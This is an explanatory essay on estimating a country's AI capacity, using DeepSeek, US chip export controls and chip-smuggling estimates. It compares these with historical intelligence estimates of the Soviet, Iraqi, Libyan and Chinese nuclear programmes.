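# Estimating a country's AI capacity: DeepSeek, chip counts and the lessons of nuclear intelligence

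## DeepSeek, AI chips and the comparison with nuclear estimates

Analysts often begin estimating what a country can do in artificial intelligence (AI) by counting its chips. Developers of leading AI models need thousands of specialised processors, and a few companies sell most of them, so an analyst who knows how many a country has bought can work out roughly what its laboratories could build. In the winter of 2024–25, the Chinese company DeepSeek weakened confidence in this method by releasing models that performed about as well as leading American ones and reporting that it had used far less computing than outsiders had believed such models needed. Some commentators compared the surprise to earlier cases in which intelligence agencies judged nuclear weapons programmes by their equipment and misjudged the people and institutions that used it.

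### What training a model involves

An AI model like DeepSeek's is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*. Developers feed the model examples, and an algorithm sets these numbers by shifting them slightly to reduce the error whenever the model's output is wrong.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI development as a sequence of stages. Developers first collect text and other data, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. During *pre-training*, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and, for the largest models, tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. *Post-training* then refines the model, for instance by rewarding it for correct answers in mathematics or code. This stage needs less computation than pre-training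 but much more human labour. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation available for, or used in, training and running AI models. It comes from *AI chips*, also known as GPUs (graphics processing units), and the best known are made by the American company Nvidia. Analysts measure compute in *GPU-hours* or *FLOP*. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, and a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. GPU-hours are easier to bill, but they are harder to compare than FLOP because newer chips do more arithmetic per hour. The size of a training run is therefore given as its total number of FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

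DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows how the first unit works. DeepSeek used 180,000 GPU-hours for every trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training text. With 2,048 chips, each trillion took about 88 hours, or 3.7 days. The full text ran to 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took a little under two months. These figures cover only the final run, not the earlier research and trial experiments.

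Models trained with the same number of GPU-hours can differ in quality. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), attributes progress in AI to computing resources, algorithms and training data. It cites estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, that computing resources have grown 4.6-fold a year and that better methods have added a further threefold improvement a year. Multiplied together, the two come to 13.8-fold a year.

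If the threefold figure is right, chip counts are harder to interpret, because a team that sets out to match a leading model one year later needs only about a third of the original compute, and two years later about a ninth. This holds only for a team that knows the current methods, so an estimate also has to take account of people. Researchers have to find the methods or learn them from others, and engineers have to keep thousands of chips working in step. CSIS points out that the overall rate of improvement is easier to forecast than which laboratory will deliver it.

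After training a model, a developer can keep the weights private and sell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading systems, or release it as an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek published its weights, along with papers on its methods. Outsiders could therefore run the models and test their quality, but they could not check the size of the company's chip stock in the same way.

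### What the United States barred, and why the H800 existed

*Export controls* here are US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China. The rules of 7 October 2022 limited a chip's total processing power and its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Chips that exceeded both limits could not be sold to China, which ruled out Nvidia's leading chip, the A100, and its upcoming successor, the H100. Officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design anything better within the rules. According to CSIS, which interviewed people in government and industry, they did not know that Nvidia could alter finished chips. Nvidia builds tiny fuses into its chips so that it can switch off defective parts. It blew fuses on the A100 to cut the interconnect speed below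 the limit, left the processing power unchanged, and sold the result as the A800. The H800, the equivalent version of the H100, needed only minor re-engineering. Officials understood the problem by December 2022, but the government did not bar the A800 and H800 until October 2023.

For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy chips close to the best in the world, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. Its engineers worked around the slow interconnect by scheduling the training so that chips kept calculating while they exchanged data. An observer who took the 2022 rules at face value would have thought Chinese laboratories had much weaker equipment than they did. That is an error in the count itself, which is different from giving a correct count too much weight, although the two mistakes look alike from outside.

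The controls also take time to work. Goodrich (2025), in *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek’s Sputnik Moment*, observed that a government cannot control what companies have already exported, and expected the rules to constrain Chinese companies later, when they tried to expand.

### Where DeepSeek came from

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng co-founded in 2015 to trade using machine learning. By 2019 it ranked as the top hedge fund in China. CSIS attributes much of DeepSeek's later strength to this business. High-speed traders make money by reacting a few billionths of a second before their rivals, so they spend heavily on unusual ways of making data centres faster, and leading American AI laboratories recruit engineers from the same industry. High-Flyer also owned more than 10,000 A100 chips by mid-2022. Only four other companies in China, all large technology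 firms, had as many.

Liang founded DeepSeek as a separate company in July 2023. Its declared aim was *artificial general intelligence*, a system that matches or surpasses people across cognitive tasks. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, written at Stanford University, says the company began as Liang's side project, staffed by new graduates and doctoral students from leading Chinese universities.

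DeepSeek (2024) announced its V3 model on 26 December 2024. The technical paper rates V3 as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) rated its performance as on par with that of OpenAI's o1.

Outsiders were surprised that the final training run had needed so little compute, and that a Chinese laboratory had managed it with researchers educated almost entirely in China. CSIS thinks only the second point should have surprised them. The fall in cost fit a trend that specialists had followed for more than a decade.

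### How close the company is to the Chinese state

Commentators compare DeepSeek with state nuclear programmes, in which governments provided the money, appointed the managers and decided how much the scientists could say. Lessons about how ministers or dictators mismanage scientists may not apply to a company whose founder uses his own money to hire whom he likes. It therefore matters whether DeepSeek is *state-adjacent*, meaning privately owned but dependent on a state, directed by it or closely tied to it.

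The record of DeepSeek's funding up to 2026 is fairly clear. High-Flyer paid for everything, and DeepSeek had taken no outside capital before the funding round that *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) described in June 2026. Specialists who looked at the company early in 2025 saw little government involvement in its history. Goodrich called it an outlier without strong links to the state, and took it as a sign that good work in China can come from places where officials do not expect it. Mok thought it unlikely that the state had planned DeepSeek's rise, and contrasted it with the electronics company Huawei, whose chip work many people regard as state-backed.

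There are signs of official favour. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 was released, and on 17 February 2025 he was among the technology executives who met Xi Jinping. The first invitation is more interesting because it came a week before R1 alarmed Western markets, so someone in Beijing had noticed the company before most foreign investors did. But an invitation is weak evidence that the state directs DeepSeek. Mok points out that Chinese rules require security reviews and official approval before a company launches an AI product, but this is also weak evidence because the same rules apply to DeepSeek's Chinese competitors.

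DeepSeek's ties to the state grew in 2026. The first funding round raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion), with 20 billion from Liang and about 2 per cent from state investors. The second round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions had joined it. *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, relays that state investors provided about 27 per cent of the money, including between 2 and 8 billion yuan each from China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and two large securities firms.

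*DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), a report in the Hangzhou press, says that DeepSeek's second-round investors paid into a holding vehicle that gives them no voting rights. The first round worked in a similar way, except that the national AI investment fund, which put in a little under 1 billion yuan, was not part of the arrangement. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports, based on company registration data, that the second-round vehicle holds 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. If state investors' share of the vehicle matches their share of the second-round money, they own a little under 5 per cent of the company through it.

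On this evidence, DeepSeek was an ordinary private firm when it built V3 and R1, subject to Chinese law and on good terms with the government by the time it released them. By the end of 2026, "state-adjacent" fits better because of its investors and political standing, though Liang still controls it. Shareholder registers are a poor guide to informal pressure, and Goodrich expected the Communist Party to watch the company closely once it was famous and perhaps to tighten its control. This matters more for forecasting DeepSeek's future than for explaining the surprise of January 2025.

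The difference in ownership also changes what an analyst has to look for. A state that wants a bomb usually has one main programme to assess. China has many AI companies, and its standing depends on the best of them. In January 2025 that was DeepSeek, which few people abroad had been watching.

### What an estimate is an estimate of

A *hardware count* is an estimate of capacity based mainly on the equipment that a country or company owns, has bought or could build. An *organizational indicator* is an observable sign of how well a group recruits, manages and learns. Critics say observers of Chinese AI gave too much weight to hardware counts and too little to teams, management and research culture. Observers may have neglected DeepSeek's team, but a closer look might have told them little, because start-ups that fail also have young graduates and flat organizations.

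Whether an estimate was wrong also depends on what the analyst was estimating. The simplest thing to estimate is how capable a country's best current model is. Once an open-weight model is released, people can download and test it, so chip counts matter to this estimate only before release, when analysts have to infer the model's capability from the resources available to build it.

The lag behind the leaders is harder to estimate. Goodrich reported that Americans had believed they were two years ahead of their Chinese rivals and, after R1, put the lead at three to six months. CSIS matched DeepSeek's models with the best American ones of mid-2024, which implies a gap of roughly half a year. Both figures are based on released models. American laboratories had already discovered some of DeepSeek's techniques and kept them secret, so a comparison of what each side knew would have shown a longer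 lag for those techniques.

The case for counting chips is much stronger when estimating a laboratory's ability to keep up, meaning whether one that is six months behind today will still be six months behind in two years. American companies can apply DeepSeek's methods on far larger stocks of hardware, and Goodrich argued that DeepSeek would need many more powerful chips to advance. After R1's release, the company had to stop accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but Goodrich thought a shortage of chips to run the model was more likely. Mok notes that DeepSeek itself acknowledged a fourfold disadvantage in compute. DeepSeek also doubled its target partway through its second funding round, and 智东西, again relaying The Information's reporting, gives the rising price of high-end Nvidia chips as one of the reasons.

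R1 was strong evidence against a two-year gap, but much weaker evidence about whether DeepSeek could stay close as the leaders spent more. An analyst in 2024 could therefore have been badly wrong about how far Chinese laboratories lagged and still right that a shortage of chips would hold them back.

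## How equipment counts misled estimates of nuclear programmes

Intelligence agencies faced a similar problem when estimating other countries' nuclear programmes. A state that wants a nuclear bomb has to produce *fissile material*, the specially processed uranium or plutonium that explodes, and this takes large plants and precise machinery. Outsiders can sometimes photograph the plants or intercept orders for parts, but it is much harder to learn whether the staff can make the equipment work or whether the government still wants a bomb. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to take longer than it did, and later thought that Iraq and Libya were closer to a bomb than they were.

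### The Soviet Union, 1945–1949

When the Second World War ended, only the United States had the bomb, and American officials disagreed about how long that would last. The historian Houghton (2014) reports in *(W)Archives* that intelligence agencies gave 1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project (the American wartime bomb programme), predicted 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never manage it. The first Soviet test took place on 29 August 1949. Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues recount in *Book Review Roundtable* that eight weeks before the test, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had estimated that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb before mid-1951.

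Groves had asked the companies that built his plants how long the Soviet Union would need to copy them. On 21 May 1945 he called G. W. Read of DuPont, the chemical company that had built the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. DuPont had once built an ammonia plant in Moscow. Read said the mechanics there were so poor that they wrecked the machinery, and that the company had struggled to find people who could run the plant. He thought the Russians would not live long enough to build another Hanford, even with full plans.

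On 1 June four executives spoke to the Interim Committee, a group of political, military and scientific leaders who were planning postwar nuclear policy.

| Executive | Time the Soviet Union would need | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, DuPont | At least four or five years for a plant like Hanford, if it already had the basic plans | Skilled labour, technicians, production facilities |
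| White, Tennessee Eastman | No date | Precision equipment, special materials, educated staff |
| Bucher, Westinghouse | At least three years for a working plant of another type, with help from captured Germans | Spare parts, precision tools |
| Rafferty, Union Carbide | At least ten years for a third type, without American knowledge | One component that would take five years to develop |

The executives discussed people as well as machines, but they dismissed Soviet skill, and Read's evidence for this was a single ammonia plant. Groves's mistake was therefore not just that he counted equipment and forgot the workforce.

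Groves was also far more pessimistic about Soviet prospects than most of the people he consulted. Carpenter's estimate was good. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, the material that Hanford produced, and the test came four years and three months after the meeting. Yet Houghton writes that Groves grew more confident in his own figure as he listened. In June 1948 he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union would need at least a decade even if the United States had sent it the complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. He pointed out that the drawings for the Oak Ridge plants alone would weigh more than 230 tons. He also believed that uranium ore was scarce and that the Soviet Union had little good ore of its own.

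Houghton blames *mirror-imaging*, the assumption that a rival must do something the way you did it. That explanation is only partly right, because the Soviet Union did follow the American technical route, and its first bomb was roughly a copy of an American one. But it did not have to repeat the search for that route. The Manhattan Project had developed several ways of making fissile material in parallel because nobody knew which would work. Carpenter and Rafferty had made their estimates conditional on the Soviets having certain knowledge, and Soviet spies obtained some of it. The National Security Archive (2005), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, attributes the Soviet bomb to "a huge effort, including espionage". Groves had asked how long Soviet industry would take to do what American industry had done. He gave too little weight to what a dictatorship could achieve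 by copying what had worked and putting enormous resources into one project.

Many American scientists also misjudged Soviet research culture. Jackson and colleagues mention that they doubted an authoritarian state with an official ideology could make such advances, and that the physicist Herbert York believed the Soviet Union was basically a backward country.

Historians still disagree about why American intelligence did so badly. In *The Nuclear Spies*, Houghton blames the break-up of Groves's centralised wartime intelligence organisation, which had correctly concluded that Germany was not close to a bomb. The three reviewers in the roundtable are not persuaded. One of them, McDonnell, points out that the Americans became sure about Germany only after they had invaded it and could question its scientists, which they could not do in Stalin's Soviet Union. Gallagher and Rovner put more weight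 on the exclusion of outside scientists from intelligence work after the war. This left officials dependent on people like Groves, and Gallagher suggests that a more centralised system might simply have spread his biases further.

### Iraq before and after the 1991 Gulf War

American intelligence agencies first underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme, although most discussions cite Iraq as an example of overestimation. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq describes this earlier mistake. President George W. Bush appointed the commission, also called the Silberman–Robb commission, to find out why the agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (WMD). In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a large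 programme with several methods of *enriching* uranium, which means processing it so that it can be used in a bomb. They concluded that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans thinks analysts learned the wrong lesson. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), he accepts that Iraq's facilities were large and well stocked, but points to how little they had produced. Iraq had spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and had only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, the government launched a crash programme to make a single bomb within months, but that also made almost no progress. If Hymans is right, analysts who had missed much of Iraq's equipment overcorrected by overrating what Iraqis could do with it.

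During the 1990s American intelligence agencies believed that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough fissile material once it restarted work. By 1997 they could not say whether it had restarted. International inspections ended in 1998, and at the end of 2000 analysts still had no firm evidence that it had. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. The CIA's view prevailed, and in October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgement, stated with moderate confidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It also stated that Iraq, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade.

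After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not tried to rebuild it. The tubes were for rockets, and had the same dimensions and alloy as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. One CIA officer had suggested getting the exact specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

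The analysts had misidentified the tubes before they drew any conclusion about capability. They were also afraid of repeating the mistake of 1990. The WMD Commission found that some of them treated evidence against their view as proof of Iraqi deception, and so dismissed Iraq's truthful statement that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story.

Bad management in Iraq made it easier for American analysts to misread the purpose of the tubes. The CIA had argued that the tubes must have a nuclear use because Iraq was asking for such exact manufacturing. The Survey Group traced part of this demand to the head of Iraq's military industry, who managed rigidly and often set unreasonable targets. The lead production engineer tightened the specifications for fear of being blamed for rejected parts. Other engineers asked for tight specifications to look effective, and nobody had time to find out why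 the rockets were inaccurate.

Evidence about people also misled analysts. The 2002 estimate cited reports that Iraq had brought many of its former nuclear scientists, engineers and managers back together. Partly because of these reports, the Department of Energy accepted that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, even though it was right about the tubes. The Survey Group found that some of the scientists had kept jobs that preserved their skills, but that their expertise as a group had decayed and many had left for better prospects abroad as the economy declined.

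### Libya, where the count was right

In Libya, the agencies counted the equipment correctly but misjudged what it could do. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) compares what they believed before Libya gave up its weapons programmes in December 2003 with what inspectors found afterwards. The agencies had a fairly accurate picture of the nuclear equipment and material Libya had bought through a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, and they seem to have identified the key people in the programme.

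Until 1999, analysts thought Libya incapable of running a serious programme. It had no high-technology industry and few trained scientists, and sanctions made it hard to buy complete systems. An estimate that year gave 2015 as the earliest date for a Libyan bomb. After reports of new activity, analysts switched to a near-worst-case estimate, and in 2001 they moved the date to 2007, assuming foreign help. The inspections showed that 2007 was unrealistic. Analysts had not allowed for the Libyan engineers' difficulties, and slow progress may have been one reason the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, gave up the programme. Analysts' earlier doubts about Libya's scientists and industry had been a better guide to its progress than the equipment it bought.

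Analysts could see Libya trying to buy components but had little information about whether it could turn them into working weapons. They often treated the attempts to buy as evidence that it could. The Commission wrote that "this equation of procurement with capability is a fundamental analytical error", since a state that can buy the parts may not be able to assemble them into a working weapon.

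It gave several reasons for the error. Many technical analysts were not trained to judge whether a country could integrate complicated systems, and they poorly understood the scientific and industrial base that a weapons programme needs. The agencies also collected far more information about purchases than about anything else, which may have led analysts to overrate that information. This bias is likely to recur in any field where invoices and shipping records make purchases easier to trace than skill.

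The Commission nevertheless regarded Libya as mostly a success for American intelligence, because knowledge of the purchases helped to persuade Libya to disarm. The 2007 date was also the earliest possible one, and the CIA had warned that technical problems could delay it. The Commission complained that the estimates gave only the date by which Libya could have a warhead, not the date by which it was likely to have one. Officials who receive only an earliest date can easily mistake it for a forecast.

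### Hymans's theory of why programmes fail

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans tries to explain why well-equipped programmes fail. He counts 17 projects in which a country's leaders firmly decided to build a bomb, leaving out countries that only explored the idea.

| Start of project | Projects | Successes | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | About 7 years |
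| 1970 or later | 10 | 3 | About 17 years |

The early group consists of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India. Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea are the later successes, and Hymans left Iran's outcome open.

If equipment and technical knowledge determined how quickly a project succeeded, the later projects should have been quicker, because by then scientists had published many of the original secrets and smugglers were selling much of the technology. Hymans finds that the usual alternative explanations are also inadequate. Lack of money does not explain the failures, since the countries that succeeded were on average poorer at the start than those that failed. Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which commits most states not to build nuclear weapons, were weak until the early 1990s, well after the slowdown began.

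His own explanation is management, and he argues that a weapons project runs well when its leaders respect the *professional autonomy* of the scientists and engineers. This means giving them ample resources, letting them control their own work and winning their emotional commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Leaders are more likely to do this in what the sociologist Max Weber called legal-rational states, where strong institutions deter politicians from interfering in technical decisions. Under *neopatrimonial* rule, a leader governs personally and can override officials and experts at will. The more such a leader wants the bomb, the more he tends to interfere, which drives out honest advice and rewards flattery.

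Hymans's cases show several kinds of damage. When Yugoslavia's President Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, the country had too few of the necessary scientists because many had emigrated. Hymans attributes this emigration partly to the foreign training that came with civilian nuclear aid. In Iraq, distrustful and domineering leaders wore down the morale of initially enthusiastic scientists. The programme made technical blunders before it ended in the crash effort of 1990. An outside observer applying the theory could look for the loss of good staff, erratic technical choices and repeated crash efforts.

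The figures support the theory less firmly than they appear to in the table. Hymans warns that every list of past weapons projects is unreliable, and he changed the one he used, removing Argentina and adding Yugoslavia and Syria. The average of 17 years is based on three countries. North Korea took 29 years, from 1980 to its first successful test in 2009, and without it the average falls to about 11.

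The drop from seven successes in seven to three in ten is harder to dismiss, but management may not be the cause. By 1970 several of the most capable countries already had the bomb, and others, such as Japan, relied on American protection and did not try to build one. The countries that started later tended to have weaker industry as well as weaker institutions, and the effects of the two are difficult to separate with only ten cases. Hymans was nevertheless confident enough in the theory to doubt that North Korea would soon enlarge or improve its arsenal.

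### China in 1964

China was poor, diplomatically isolated and politically unstable when it began its nuclear project in 1955. Chairman Mao Zedong distrusted experts and ruled in much the way that Hymans associates with failure. Yet China exploded its first nuclear device in 1964, three years ahead of its original target.

Hymans, drawing on the historians John Lewis and Xue Litai, gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who headed the project. Nie valued professional skill above political reliability, which was unusual in Maoist China, and said that as a manager he served the experts. Hymans thinks the timing shows how much Nie's approach mattered. If the project had merely kept to its schedule, it would have been unfinished in 1966, when Mao launched the Cultural Revolution and sent many scientists to work on farms. The turmoil stalled China's nuclear submarine project.

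The story supports Hymans's claim that good management matters, but it makes his theory harder to use. An analyst in 1960 who classified China by its political system would have predicted failure, as would one who looked at its economy. To predict correctly, the analyst would have had to know how one general ran his laboratories, which a secretive state would try to hide.

Two reviewers made similar points in McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*. Matthew Fuhrmann noted that the Soviet Union under Stalin was also a neopatrimonial state, yet it ran the second-fastest bomb project in history. He accepted that management matters, but thought Hymans had not shown how much compared with other causes, such as how badly a leader wants the bomb. Gaurav Kampani argued that Mao's government interfered in its bomb project more than Saddam Hussein's did in Iraq's. Saddam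 largely left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, but they still achieved little. Kampani blamed the authoritarian style of the scientist in charge, a shortage of skilled people and weak industry. He also asked why the same government had succeeded with ballistic missiles and chemical weapons.

Hymans replied that "institutions are not destiny". He placed states on a spectrum, and in China he saw a long contest between Mao and a faction around President Liu Shaoqi that favoured orderly administration. In his account, the nuclear project did well when Liu's faction was ahead. In Iraq, he wrote, the scientists had always worked under threat from Saddam, and the pressure became unbearable after Saddam's son-in-law took over the nuclear programme in 1987.

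This answers the criticism that the theory is too crude. But if exceptional managers and shifting factions can cancel the effect of a country's institutions, the theory is better at explaining outcomes afterwards than at predicting them. Kampani's point about industry is also a reminder that equipment and skilled labour do matter. Groves was right to ask about them, but he misjudged how long the Soviet Union would take to get them.

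### How often the estimates were right

Writers on intelligence often discuss the Soviet Union, Iraq and Libya because the agencies made conspicuous mistakes there, so these cases are weak evidence of how often estimates fail. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) examined a broader sample of American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Nearly 80 per cent of those Miller could test were correct.

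Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* counts an assessment as correct if analysts gave better than even odds to something that then happened within the stated period, or worse than even odds to something that did not. Miller tested 199 assessments and excluded another 54, about a fifth of the total, because words such as "could" or "might" made them too vague to test. The share of correct assessments rose from 39 per cent in 1957 to 56 per cent in 1958 and 92 per cent in 1960, and stayed above 80 per cent in 1961 and 1963.

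Most of the early mistakes were false alarms. A State Department report of May 1957, which the Wilson Center describes as the first comprehensive American study of the problem, correctly predicted a French bomb within ten years but also predicted Swedish and West German ones. Miller thinks analysts learned from such errors. Between 1960 and 1966, 84 per cent of their 51 positive predictions were correct, so they did not improve simply by answering "no" every time. But West Germany and Japan each account for 20 of the 199 assessments, which makes the sample less varied than its size suggests.

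Miller's result is about intentions, whereas Groves's forecast and the 2007 date for Libya were about capability. A good record on whether Japan wanted a bomb does not show that the same analysts could judge how fast China would build one. The result bears more directly on the 2002 Iraq estimate, which was wrong about whether a programme existed. Miller also doubts that better photographs explain the improvement. Early American spy satellites concentrated on countries such as China, India and Israel, but assessments improved most for Japan and for allies in Europe. Photographs of a nuclear plant are better evidence of a country's capability than of its intentions.

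Other studies disagree about the overall record, partly because they assess different things. A researcher writing for Good Authority calculated that British and American estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time, and continental European ones only half the time. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed forecasts by independent experts and intelligence agencies and found them persistently inaccurate, usually because they overestimated the number of nuclear states. The conference paper *Misunderestimation* (2006) describes an American record of overestimating some programmes and underestimating others.

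*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s. It finds that analysts did not generally exaggerate, except where they expected an arms race, and that having more information did not automatically make their assessments more accurate. Judgements of accuracy can also depend heavily on how forecasts are scored. In one of the paper's examples, Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee predicted in 1969 that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested a device five years and four months later, so the forecast was correct, but it would have been little use to a minister who relied on it.

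### Three errors to keep apart

These cases contain three mistakes. The first, *scarcity taken as incapacity*, is to see that a rival lacks something and conclude that it cannot succeed, without asking whether it could find, copy or do without the missing thing. Groves made this mistake when he treated shortages of skilled workers, precision equipment and ore as barriers that would last for decades. A correct count does not prevent it, because the shortage may be real.

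Treating purchases as capability leads analysts to overestimate a rival. They see that it has the parts and assume it can make them work, as American agencies did when they brought forward their estimate of when Libya could build a nuclear weapon. The remedy is evidence about the people who have to use the equipment, though this can also mislead, as the case of Iraq's reassembled scientists shows.

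*Mirror-imaging* can push an estimate either way. Groves overestimated how long the Soviet Union would need because he expected it to take as long as American industry would have taken in the same position. An analyst who assumes that a less skilled foreign team will use its machines as well as an American one would underestimate the time. Mirror-imaging also overlaps with the mistake about scarcity. Someone who believed that DeepSeek needed as many chips as an American laboratory, and therefore could not compete, would have made both errors.

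## Counting the chips a laboratory or country has

An analyst counting chips must first decide which ones to include. A laboratory may own some chips, rent others and use only a few of them for a particular model. The number it used in one training run can therefore be far smaller than the number it owns, which can in turn be smaller than the number it has access to.

Chips also differ in speed, so recent estimates convert them into *H100-equivalents*. Analysts divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind common in AI, by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiply by the number of chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a spring 2026 estimate by the newsletter ChinaTalk, counts an A100 as a little under a third of an H100. It counts the H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the United States tightened its export rules in October 2023, as 15 per cent. The unit suits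 training better than it suits running finished models, because fast memory helps with that work. The H20 has unusually fast memory and, according to ChinaTalk, is arguably better than the H100 at running finished models.

### Company accounts and customs records

The easiest chips to count are those that listed companies sell openly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* describes the usual sources, including earnings reports, other company disclosures and analysts' coverage. Nvidia's accounts give revenue, so researchers have to estimate the number of chips from that. CSIS notes that Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to October 2023, but that this figure included chips few customers used for AI.

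Estimates are more reliable for chips sold in only one market. Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, unlike the A800, H800 and H20, so ChinaTalk is less sure of its figure of about 198,000 A100s for China. It estimates that China legally bought the equivalent of 460,000 H100s across all foreign AI chips, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 395,000 to 570,000.

A seller's accounts identify the first buyer, who may send the chips on to another country. Customs records can reveal some of these onward shipments, because the exporting and importing countries should both record them. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

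Smuggling would produce such a gap, but differences in bookkeeping can too. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) explains that China records where goods were made, whereas Taiwan records where it sends them. If a Taiwanese server reaches China through Malaysia, China lists it as Taiwanese and Taiwan lists it as an export to Malaysia. This helps explain why China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which the export rules do not cover.

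Nanos and colleagues therefore looked at prices. The Malaysian and Indonesian shipments averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which they consider too expensive for anything but AI hardware. They estimate the trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. They write for SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor consulting firm that sells the underlying data.

Customs data also depend on accurate declarations. In October 2026 Malaysia intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of AI servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). A search of the server category would have missed it. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, combined trade data with Chinese government records and corporate data, and identified university purchases as one way restricted chips probably reach China.

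### Smuggled chips

Nobody has a direct count of smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but that the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first starts outside China, with chips that went missing or were allegedly diverted, which totalled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch lowered this figure to allow for allegations that may be false and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators had detected between 10 and 80 per cent of the trade, most likely about 25 per cent, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate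 fraud. The second method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells.

| Epoch's method | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion outside China | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale inside China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The two results are close, but they are not fully independent, because some of the same cases appear in both. Epoch also based much of its resale method on the CNAS model. ChinaTalk, which estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, took its figure for 2024 directly from CNAS. The agreement between the three organisations is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

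A single case can also change the result considerably. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over servers that allegedly went to China. When ChinaTalk added the case to its model, the median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, could move the total the other way. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them in an audit. The missing 50,000 make up almost two-fifths of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations, although Epoch's model allowed for the possibility that none of them reached China. Nvidia has since said that it found substantially all of the chips in other warehouses, but did not say how many were there. Megaspeed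 denies smuggling.

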